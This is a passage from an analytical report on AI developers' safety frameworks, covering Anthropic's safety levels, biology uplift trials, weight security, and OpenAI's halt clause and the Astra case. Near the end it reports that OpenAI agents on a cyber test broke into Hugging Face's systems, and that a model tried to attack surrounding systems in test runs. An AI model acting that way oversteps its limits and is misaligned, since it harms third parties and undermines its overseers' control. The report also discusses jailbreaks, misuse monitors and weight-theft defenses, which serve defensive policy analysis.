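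Anthropic said it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results, but did not name it. It may well be the trial that Hong and colleagues reported. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund that trial, and the paper thanks Anthropic staff for their help. But *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, lists three funders, and Anthropic itself is not one of them. Also, on 24 February, six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper, Karnofsky wrote that the results of the trial Anthropic had supported were forthcoming. He may have drafted that sentence earlier, or he may have meant another trial.

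Anthropic complained that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. That was true of this trial. A researcher who helped run it wrote for METR (2026) that companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. A team of four worked on it for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of one of the leading biology benchmarks, so the researcher thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

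The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are still informative. Companies would continue to run the quick tests on each new model. This could work if a company offers its model only through its own service, because it can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial result. It would work much less well for a model whose weights are public, since nobody can recall the copies.

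Trials with experts would be harder still, although experts may be the first people models help to do something truly dangerous. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could replace the rare expertise needed to design and use a novel chemical or biological weapon, and it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below it. In an independent assessment of the public evidence, MCNAIR notes that most of the case for this conclusion depends on evaluations by people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

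### Acting on what a developer cannot rule out

Developers have responded to this uncertainty by applying safeguards before they have proof that a model has a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards of ASL-3, which include filters for requests about weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution, because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser and other software. It treated the agent as highly capable in biology and applied the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

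Anthropic was more cautious than Karnofsky had proposed. He suggested that developers assume a model has a dangerous ability once it passes the limit eval, because no practical test remains that could show otherwise. Anthropic acted when Opus 4 had done well on easier tests but still scored below the threshold in the planning trial.

The main advantage is that developers don't have to wait for proof. Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Had it waited for this evidence, it would have spent those months offering Opus 4 and several stronger models without the new safeguards. So the premise that developers can act early enough held up reasonably well here, but only because the safeguards were ready. The researcher writing for METR estimates that the filters probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and advises companies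 to start such work before any trial shows a need.

If models turn out to give novices little help, the filters will have obstructed scientists' legitimate questions for nothing. Anthropic considered the burden on its own operations reasonable, and it can adjust the filters as it learns more. But it doubts that the safeguards for more capable models will be as manageable. When the evidence is too weak to rule out a danger, a company may willingly add a filter, but it will be much less willing to stop selling a model or training the next one.

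The practice also depends on what evidence a company accepts as ruling out a capability. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one of its internal test suites for AI research would let it rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 and came close to the maximum on most tasks in another suite. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the risk from automated research was "very low", relying heavily on its staff's judgement that the model was still far from able to automate the company's research.

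That conclusion may be correct. Matching one junior researcher on a test falls far short of automating a large research team, so exceeding 0.6 did not by itself show danger. But once the numerical test could no longer provide reassurance, the company relied on softer evidence and still reached a reassuring conclusion. METR (2026), which saw some non-public material for its external review, did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion and found significant problems with the rigour of the report's analysis.

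Karnofsky has said that he felt enormous pressure at Anthropic to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because under the company's earlier policy, reaching the higher thresholds would have obliged it to slow down or pause. He did not think that the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Even so, a rule to err on the side of caution is harder to follow when caution means slowing down or pausing, and that is when outside reviewers are most needed.

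Another drawback is that a precaution can reduce a company's reason to find out more. Anthropic now gives ASL-3 safeguards to every model at least about as capable as Opus 4. It reserves its expensive planning trial for weaker models, where the result could change which safeguards they get. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but the company did not run the trial on Opus 4.6, so outsiders have less direct evidence about the models that worry them most.

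### Persuading other people

Anthropic had hoped that the whole industry would respond when a model reached an important threshold. If one of its models could support the production of biological weapons from start to finish, Anthropic would protect that model and use the evidence to ask other companies and governments to act. Their help mattered especially for the most demanding safeguards, which Anthropic did not expect to achieve alone.

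OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies now use filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU began to require developers to publish their frameworks. These successes came mostly from the existence of a framework, and Anthropic found little sign that reaching a threshold had itself created agreement. By February 2026 it saw no meaningful US federal progress on safety.

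"We cannot show that the risk is low" may be a good enough reason for a company to protect its own model, but it will do little to persuade a sceptical competitor or legislator, who will want to know whether the risk is high. Karnofsky came to think he was wrong to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious danger, yet late enough to convince governments to act. In biology, the point at which companies need to act has come before the evidence that would convince governments, which is still missing.

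Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth, so better tests might not have changed much. But some evidence suggests that informative studies can reduce disagreement among experts. Before the laboratory results were available, forecasters expected 12 percent of novices to complete the core tasks without models and 27 percent with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged to a notably narrower range after they learned the actual results and saw one another's predictions.

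They also predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful. A clear result could therefore influence people, at least those who already take such studies seriously. The METR post adds that experts used to disagree about how much novices could achieve unaided. Now that there is a baseline, they should find it easier to interpret a larger benefit in a later trial. So far, though, the evidence has led some people to lower their estimates of the risk, which does not help the case for stricter rules.

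Thresholds may be more persuasive in cybersecurity, where testers can watch a model carry out an attack and need not rely on novices in a laboratory. OpenAI at first could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, and less than a month later it found that the model had.

### Thresholds that people might have written in 2020

Some people concerned about AI risk draw a harsher conclusion from this record and propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, which treat the conditions people would have written several years ago as binding now. They argue that a cautious person in 2020 would have wanted developers to stop and work out safeguards if an AI system seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close, and companies have not stopped. On this view, companies should pause at least until safety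 researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

Supporters accept that people can dispute whether a model has met a given condition. They think this hardly matters, because developers should act when a system looks potentially dangerous rather than wait until it definitely is. Anthropic and OpenAI used similar reasoning in biology, but supporters demand a pause, which costs far more than a filter.

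The main reply is that many of the old thresholds would have been poor proxies for danger. A drafter in 2020 could easily have set the threshold at the point where an AI system outperforms expert virologists on laboratory problems. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In a trial that summer, novices who could use o3 and other leading models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices who could not. The trial was too small to prove that models with such scores are harmless, but it shows that a threshold that sounds alarming in advance may be a poor measure of what people can actually do. Similarly, a model that misleads its testers in an artificial experiment may not mislead people in ordinary use.

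No one can check what conditions people would have written in 2020, and hindsight makes it easy to remember the ones that models have since met and forget the ones they have not. The response people would have called for is just as uncertain, because a drafter who had considered the drawbacks of a pause might have asked for closer study instead.

Still, a company can call almost any threshold a poor proxy once a model has passed it, and the company that would have to pause has the strongest reason to do so. The claim is more credible when it rests on a harder test, such as a laboratory trial, than when it appears only after it is clear what complying would require. Drafters could make the difference easier to see by stating in advance which later findings would justify setting a threshold aside. A rule based on virology questions, for example, could specify how large a laboratory trial would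 have to be, and how small a benefit it would have to find, before a developer could ignore the model's score.

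## Writing safeguards for models that do not yet exist

Safeguards take time to build, so someone has to decide what they should achieve before the model they are meant for exists. Anthropic has tried this in public for longer than any other company. It described one set of safeguards in 2023 and had them working in 2025. It never described the next set in any detail, and in 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

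### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US biosafety levels, which set out how laboratories should handle dangerous organisms. The biosafety rules covered organisms that already existed, so their writers could study even the most dangerous ones. But Anthropic was writing rules for systems that nobody had built, and it compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it".

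In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, ASL-1 covered systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and required nothing. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. An ASL-2 model might give information about weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be much use. The ASL-2 safeguards were largely things Anthropic already did or had recently promised the White House. The company trained models to refuse harmful requests, scanned conversations for misuse, and protected the weights against opportunistic thieves.

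ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic had to secure such a model's weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them, and a state could do so only at significant expense. It could deploy the model only after world-class experts had attacked the safeguards, probably for many dozens of hours per topic, and failed to extract seriously useful help. Anthropic expected these requirements to become relevant "in the next year or two", and it applied them 20 months later, within the forecast period.

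Anthropic thought it was too early to define ASL-4 with confidence, but guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in some area, survive on its own in the real world, or greatly help a malicious AI project. Stealing its weights would have to be prohibitively expensive for a state, even one with help from many of the company's employees and from the model itself. Anthropic expected this to take new research and "multiple years of advance planning". It also wanted outside audits and an evidence-backed argument that the model would not try to undermine its safeguards. It did not try to define levels above ASL-4.

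Anthropic promised to define each level before it was needed. The policy's introduction says that Anthropic would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but the detailed commitment is narrower. Anthropic had to describe ASL-4 capabilities and design tests for their warning signs before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. It could leave the safeguards until a model came close to ASL-4, but would then have to stop training until it had fully defined the level and put its security measures in place. Anthropic could learn from the tests that the next danger was near, but the policy did not require it to start early enough on work that it expected to take several years.

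Anthropic loosened the scheme before it reached ASL-3. In October 2024 it replaced many of the specific ASL-3 measures with outcomes it would have to demonstrate, so that it could change methods as it learned more. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explains in its list of changes that dangerous capabilities do not come neatly grouped into levels.

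The same update met part of the abandoned promise by setting out which capabilities would need more than ASL-3. It added a threshold, CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), for the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It also split an existing threshold for AI research into two levels. The higher one, AI R&D-5, is the ability to speed up AI development dramatically, which Anthropic defined as roughly a thousandfold growth in effective compute within a year, an increase that would have taken two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

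The safeguards for these capabilities were still almost entirely unspecified. Version 2.2, from May 2025, says that CBRN-4 will probably require ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic plans to explain "in a future update". For AI R&D-5, it requires at least protection against theft by states, and perhaps something stronger that it does not describe. It contains no standard for ASL-5.

### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

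When Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, it concentrated on blocking universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's refusals and filters. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that making a biological weapon takes a long time and many of the steps can fail, so an attacker would need to keep coming back for help. A jailbreak that works only once would therefore be much less useful than one that works every time, so Anthropic could aim for a narrower and more achievable goal than stopping every dangerous answer.

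The main defence is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, language models that check what users send to Claude and what it writes back, and block a narrow class of harmful content. To train them, Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that divided uses of its models into three groups: prohibited, permissible but close to dangerous, and clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. Slower systems look through conversations afterwards for anything the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks. It then generates many variations of each jailbreak and retrains a classifier on them, aiming to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks.

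The bounty programme and other tests found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it found ways to fix. The classifiers wrongly block some legitimate questions and moderately increase the cost of running the model. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Most of the evidence comes from tests that Anthropic ran or organised. It is fairly good evidence that the classifiers made jailbreaks harder to find, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker with months to spare.

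Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place to protect the weights. Many are standard practice at careful companies, such as requiring two people to authorise access. A more unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Because the weights are very large, this limit slows down a thief who has already broken in. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabits per second, copying them out would take more than nine days, during which security staff could notice the traffic and cut it off. Anthropic called its first version of these limits preliminary, and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish unnoticed.

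The security measures Anthropic listed in 2023 did not include limits on outgoing data, and the first policy mentioned only "classifiers or similar technologies" for detecting misuse. Anthropic had written down roughly what the safeguards should achieve, and its staff later worked out how, as one would hope when safeguards are written in advance.

But Anthropic also changed what the safeguards had to achieve. The 2024 version of its policy no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand states that specifically target the company. In May 2025, the month it launched Opus 4, Anthropic also excluded employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. It reasoned that biological misuse becomes dangerous when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. This is plausible, but Anthropic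 made the exclusion just as it had to certify that it met the standard, when a change is hardest to trust. A post from the day of the launch was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

### Why the target moved people

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required robustness, but he gives more credit to how it helped people across the company work together. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep the classifiers running cheaply. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling access to Claude ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy with other things or had their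 own ideas about what was dangerous. A public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to help, and a designated official tracked decisions that might endanger that goal.

Anthropic's published report on the safeguards had a similar effect. Karnofsky says that when staff considered weakening a filter, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. They could still make the change, but they needed a reason they were willing to publish.

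Painter (2025), METR's policy director, reports a similar effect at other companies in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, where he says such policies lead companies to hire more people for security and safety. Executives may regard this work as good publicity with little connection to the product. Once a policy ties it to capabilities, they can see that a missing safeguard might delay their next model.

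Both men helped develop or promote these policies, and neither can show what the companies would have done without the policies. Karnofsky is also unsure whether protecting against this one kind of misuse was worth all the effort.

He is less positive about the effect on security. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security staff faster, which he considers good. It also directed much of the staff's attention to protecting the model weights, especially by limiting outgoing data. He thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

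Anthropic staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data. Version 2.2 adopted the lower standard.

### Protection against states

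The standard vocabulary for this kind of security comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) define five security levels by the kind of attacker a company should be able to withstand. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL2 is meant to stop professional criminals looking for easy targets. SL3 covers organised cybercrime groups and insiders. SL4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 covers operations to which the most capable states give top priority. According to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, the study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimates which attackers could use each.

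Few companies say publicly how secure they are. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is roughly comparable to SL3, but has been weaker against insiders since the May 2025 exclusion.

ASL-4 would have required protection against attacks by states. Nevo and colleagues call SL5 "currently not possible" and expect a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. The problem is worse for a model that people can use over the internet. The study, as quoted by SecurityWeek, calls protecting such a model against the most capable attackers "currently not feasible".

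In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would reach CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect such models from state-backed theft by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be nearly the same. This claim goes further than RAND's, which concerns only the top security level. Anthropic never said whether ASL-4 meant SL4, SL5 or something between them, and the answer could have determined whether the target was very hard to meet or impossible.

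The vague target did not create the urgency that ASL-3 had. According to Karnofsky, staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He had suspected from the start that protection against states might be out of reach if dangerous models arrived quickly. He supported the goal anyway, because companies could object to anything they thought impossible, some things might turn out easier than they looked, and people could agree on what was desirable and work out the rest later. He had not expected it to be so hard to change a policy once outsiders saw it as a binding promise.

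Protecting model weights may also leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level scheme to the techniques and know-how developers use to improve AI systems, and identifies 44 ways of stealing them. Some of these insights are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation, so a limit on outgoing data, which slows the theft of a huge file, would not stop an employee from sharing a training method from memory. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it, but the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 is about the weights.

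### Three conditions for a target

Karnofsky concludes from these cases that a company should set itself public targets that are ambitious, achievable, and "robustly beneficial", meaning that they will still be worth the effort if the future differs from what the company expects. Protection against jailbreaks was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. Protection against states was too far out of reach to guide anyone's work. ASL-3 security was partly achievable, but he is not certain that it was the best use of the security team's time.

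He thinks the original approach went wrong by asking what would make the risk low, then turning the answer into a plan for one company. Since 2026 Anthropic has separately published recommendations for what the whole industry should do to keep risk low and a Roadmap of what it intends to do itself. When staff chose the Roadmap's goals, they asked the people who would do the work whether the goals were achievable, and tried to imagine circumstances in which they would regret having promised to meet them.

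The conditions are sensible but easier to apply in hindsight. In 2023 and 2024, reliably preventing jailbreaks was an open research problem, so a drafter who insisted on achievable targets might have cut the requirement that Karnofsky now regards as the policy's main success. He admits that it only "turned out" to be achievable. Cautious drafters would probably make this mistake often, because the targets that produce new technology tend to look doubtful at the start.

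Whether a developer can meet a requirement also depends equally on its size and the time it has. Painter mentions that fewer than 30 people can be enough to build a frontier model. One person told him that a team of that size might have to stop its research and move everyone to security to meet the proposed security levels. A larger company could comply without stopping. Two years was too short for Anthropic to prepare for ASL-4, but the company had already said in 2023 that the work would take several years. If the relevant models arrive in early 2028, it will have had more than four years since then. Starting earlier might not have been enough, given RAND's view that SL5 needs outside help, but the delay was part of the reason Anthropic could not prepare in time.

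When the company that must meet a target also decides what is achievable, it has an obvious reason to underestimate what it can do. A separate statement of what would make the risk low lets outsiders see how far the company's plans fall short, but it does not make the company close the gap.

### A law that demanded missing technology

Legislatures have sometimes required technology that nobody could yet sell. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress told carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90 percent from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. Congress based these figures on estimates of how clean the air had to be to protect people's health, and left carmakers to work out how to comply. Karnofsky now advises companies against setting targets this way. A carmaker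 that ignored the limits risked a penalty of up to $10,000 per car.

The act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone each deadline by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and the technology was still not available. The agency refused the first requests in 1972. A federal appeals court made it reconsider in 1973, partly because wrongly refusing an extension could harm the industry much more than wrongly granting one would harm the air. The agency then granted the extra year but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. To meet them, carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases. Most new American cars in the 1975 model year had one.

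Congress further delayed the full limits in 1974, during the energy crisis. The EPA postponed them again in 1975 because it feared the converters might give off sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress set new dates and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram per mile.

| Pollutant | Full limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | When the full limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
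| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 |

Carmakers missed every original deadline, and were almost two decades late with nitrogen oxides. Still, they put a new technology into millions of cars within five years of the act, and they eventually met all three limits. Without the law, they would very likely have taken longer. A target can therefore be useful even if nobody can meet it on time, which counts against requiring every target to be achievable.

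The comparison with AI safeguards has limits, however. Engineers had been working on catalysts for car exhaust since the 1950s, so the law pushed an existing idea into mass production. While its competitors were asking for more time, Honda also showed that a new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a converter. No AI developer has shown that it can meet SL5. Regulators could also measure a car's emissions on a test stand, whereas security is harder to verify because attackers adapt to defenses and can go undetected. A company that has found no intrusion by foreign intelligence services cannot be sure that none has occurred, or that it will keep them out next year.

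The act applied to every company that sold cars in the United States, so no carmaker could gain an advantage there by ignoring it. Lead ruins catalytic converters, and carmakers could not make petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. Under the act, the EPA required larger stations to sell it from 1974. SL5 also depends on outsiders, but Anthropic's policy could not oblige the national security community to help or competitors to accept the same burdens.

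The missed deadlines also did harm that people could limit later. Americans breathed dirtier air for extra years, which damaged their health, but the cars that caused it eventually wore out. A state that steals a dangerous model's weights can keep them for good, so extending a deadline for protecting weights is much riskier.

Karnofsky's condition therefore suits one company's promise about its own work better than it suits a law. A legislature can set requirements beyond what is currently possible if it binds all the competitors, arranges the help they need and can tolerate some delay. AI legislation could meet the first two conditions, but it might not meet the third for the worst risks.

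### How far ahead companies now specify safeguards

Most developers describe safeguards in detail for roughly one level of danger beyond ordinary models, and say much less about higher levels. The table shows Anthropic's approach since its 2026 rewrite, and the other three companies' frameworks as of the end of 2025.

| Framework | What it specifies in advance | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
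| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | ASL-3 safeguards, which are already in use, and the goals in its Roadmap | Specific measures for more capable models; it recommends that developers argue from evidence that the risk is low |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Security controls and examples of misuse safeguards for models with "High" capability | Safeguards for "Critical" capability; development halts until OpenAI has specified them |
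| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | A recommended security level, based on RAND's, for its misuse and AI research thresholds, up to SL4 for automated AI research | Most deployment safeguards, which it assesses case by case; ways to control models whose reasoning people cannot monitor |
| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Who may have access to a model at each level of risk, and whether Meta may release it | The particular measures that would lower the risk, which it chooses for each model |

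Google DeepMind plans furthest ahead on security, probably because RAND had already defined a scale of security levels. A company can adopt "SL4" as a target without having to define it, and outsiders can look up what it means. But SL4 only specifies which attackers the company should withstand, so the company still has to work out how. No comparable scale exists for safeguards against a model that works against its developers. For those safeguards, the frameworks rely mainly on monitoring, or on arguments that someone will have to make once the model exists.

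Meta's approach needs the least technical foresight, since a company can restrict access to a model without knowing how to make it safe. It also gives the safety team the least guidance on which safeguards to develop. In April 2025, OpenAI did not specify safeguards for its top capability level, and GPT-6 Astra reached that level in cybersecurity less than eighteen months later.

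## Rules that halt development until safeguards are specified

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) left the safeguards for its top capability level, Critical, unspecified. If a model reaches this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI first had to apply this clause in August 2026.

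A halt clause suits drafters who can describe a danger but don't yet know how to protect against it. It also makes an unprepared company lose time and revenue, instead of letting it continue without safeguards while the public bears the risk. Those losses give the company a reason to start work on safeguards early, but also a reason to interpret the clause loosely or abandon it. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in February 2026.

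### How OpenAI's clause works

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It assesses whether each could lead to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI may train a High model under suitable security and needs full safeguards only before release. For a Critical model, it needs them during development, even if it never plans to release it.

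In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks on how many attacks people can carry out, for example by running entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

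OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had already barred further development at the Critical level, but on different terms.

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Where a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws | "All software projects" | Many well-defended critical systems |
| What stops | Work that increases capabilities; safety work may continue | "Further development", with no stated exception |
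| What ends the halt | Safeguards that are in place and bring the risk down to High | Safeguards and security controls that OpenAI has specified |
| Outside check | A third-party audit, in OpenAI's worked example | Third-party testing, if OpenAI thinks it necessary and good testers are available |

In 2025 OpenAI made the clause easier to trigger and easier to lift. The old wording referred to a model that could break into every piece of software, which no test could confirm, although both versions include an alternative condition about new kinds of attack. The clause is easier to lift because a company can specify a safeguard by writing a document, although a document alone would not be enough under the 2025 version. Elsewhere in that version, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it develops a Critical model, but it gives no figure for what is sufficient.

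An advisory group of OpenAI staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. An escape clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has developed or released a model with the same level of capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It did not cite this clause in its posts about Astra.

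### The Astra case

In 2023, OpenAI gave a similar hypothetical example in which staff forecast that a model will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. In the example, the company stops training the model, puts safeguards in place and has an outside auditor check them before going further.

In reality OpenAI had much less notice. On 7 August 2026 it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had run the decisive evaluations over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the weights. It also began monitoring all agentic use of Astra and promised to test the model with government agencies and AI safety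 organisations.

On 18 August OpenAI described a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements and continued, but a significant number of other tasks stayed paused.

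OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to slower systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models need to run. This is a substantial ongoing use of computing power, but it is much less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing if most training needs no such monitoring.

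OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September but initially limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, attributed the restriction to concerns about hacking.

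### Whether OpenAI honoured the clause

Early press reports treated the slowdown as the framework working as intended. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required it. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested it might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

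OpenAI also acted sooner than the clause's wording required. The clause applies to a model with Critical capability, and the company began restricting work on Astra 25 days before it concluded that the model had that capability. If it had waited for that conclusion, it would have spent those 25 days developing a Critical model under its old security.

The safeguards improved as well. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests that tempted a model to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of one set of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so it might have achieved some of this improvement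 without a halt.

The clause probably did not cause the two-week pause. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused training after that incident to make its training systems more secure. If the pause was over when OpenAI reported it on 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. But according to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so its explanations are not entirely consistent. Only the pause in non-compliant Astra work and the monitoring of all Astra's tool use clearly followed from the Astra finding.

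Whether those measures amount to a halt depends on what "further development" means. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary written when the 2025 version was new, sums up the Critical level as "do not train further" and says the company should ideally return to an earlier saved version of the model. On that reading, OpenAI should have stopped all Astra training on 7 August, but it did not. OpenAI evidently thought it could continue any work that met its new security requirements.

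The wording allows that interpretation, provided OpenAI had already specified what a Critical model requires. Its 7 August announcement lists kinds of security controls it was still implementing. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks. Neither post includes a complete Critical standard or the date one was ready, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI trained Astra under a finished standard or wrote the standard during training.

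Another objection is that OpenAI both wrote the requirements and decided that it had met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary from before Astra, says that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The refusal figures for Astra illustrate the problem. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who made five attempts would get past them at least once about 36 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, other filters may catch what the model does not refuse, and a single answer falls far short of a successful attack. The safeguards may well be sufficient, but the framework contains no number that would let anyone outside OpenAI check.

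Outside testers helped look for weaknesses in Astra's safeguards, but OpenAI's account of the restart on 28 August mentions nothing like the audit in its 2023 example. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times wrote that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which does this work, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

OpenAI probably complied with the 2025 version of the clause, because it had requirements in place by the time it formally found that Astra was Critical. It is much less clear that the company would have satisfied the 2023 version, which also applied to models it only expected to become Critical and required working safeguards before development continued.

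The clause did less to encourage early preparation. OpenAI had known since April 2025 that it had not specified safeguards for this level, and it had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, a sign that the next level might be close. But it was still defining security requirements in the summer. Being unprepared delayed parts of its work by a few weeks, which may be too small a penalty to make a company prepare earlier.

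### Harm during training and testing

The Hugging Face incident also showed a different weakness, since a company could follow the halt clause perfectly and still have such an incident. Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, was not involved, so the clause did not apply to the model behind the agents responsible.

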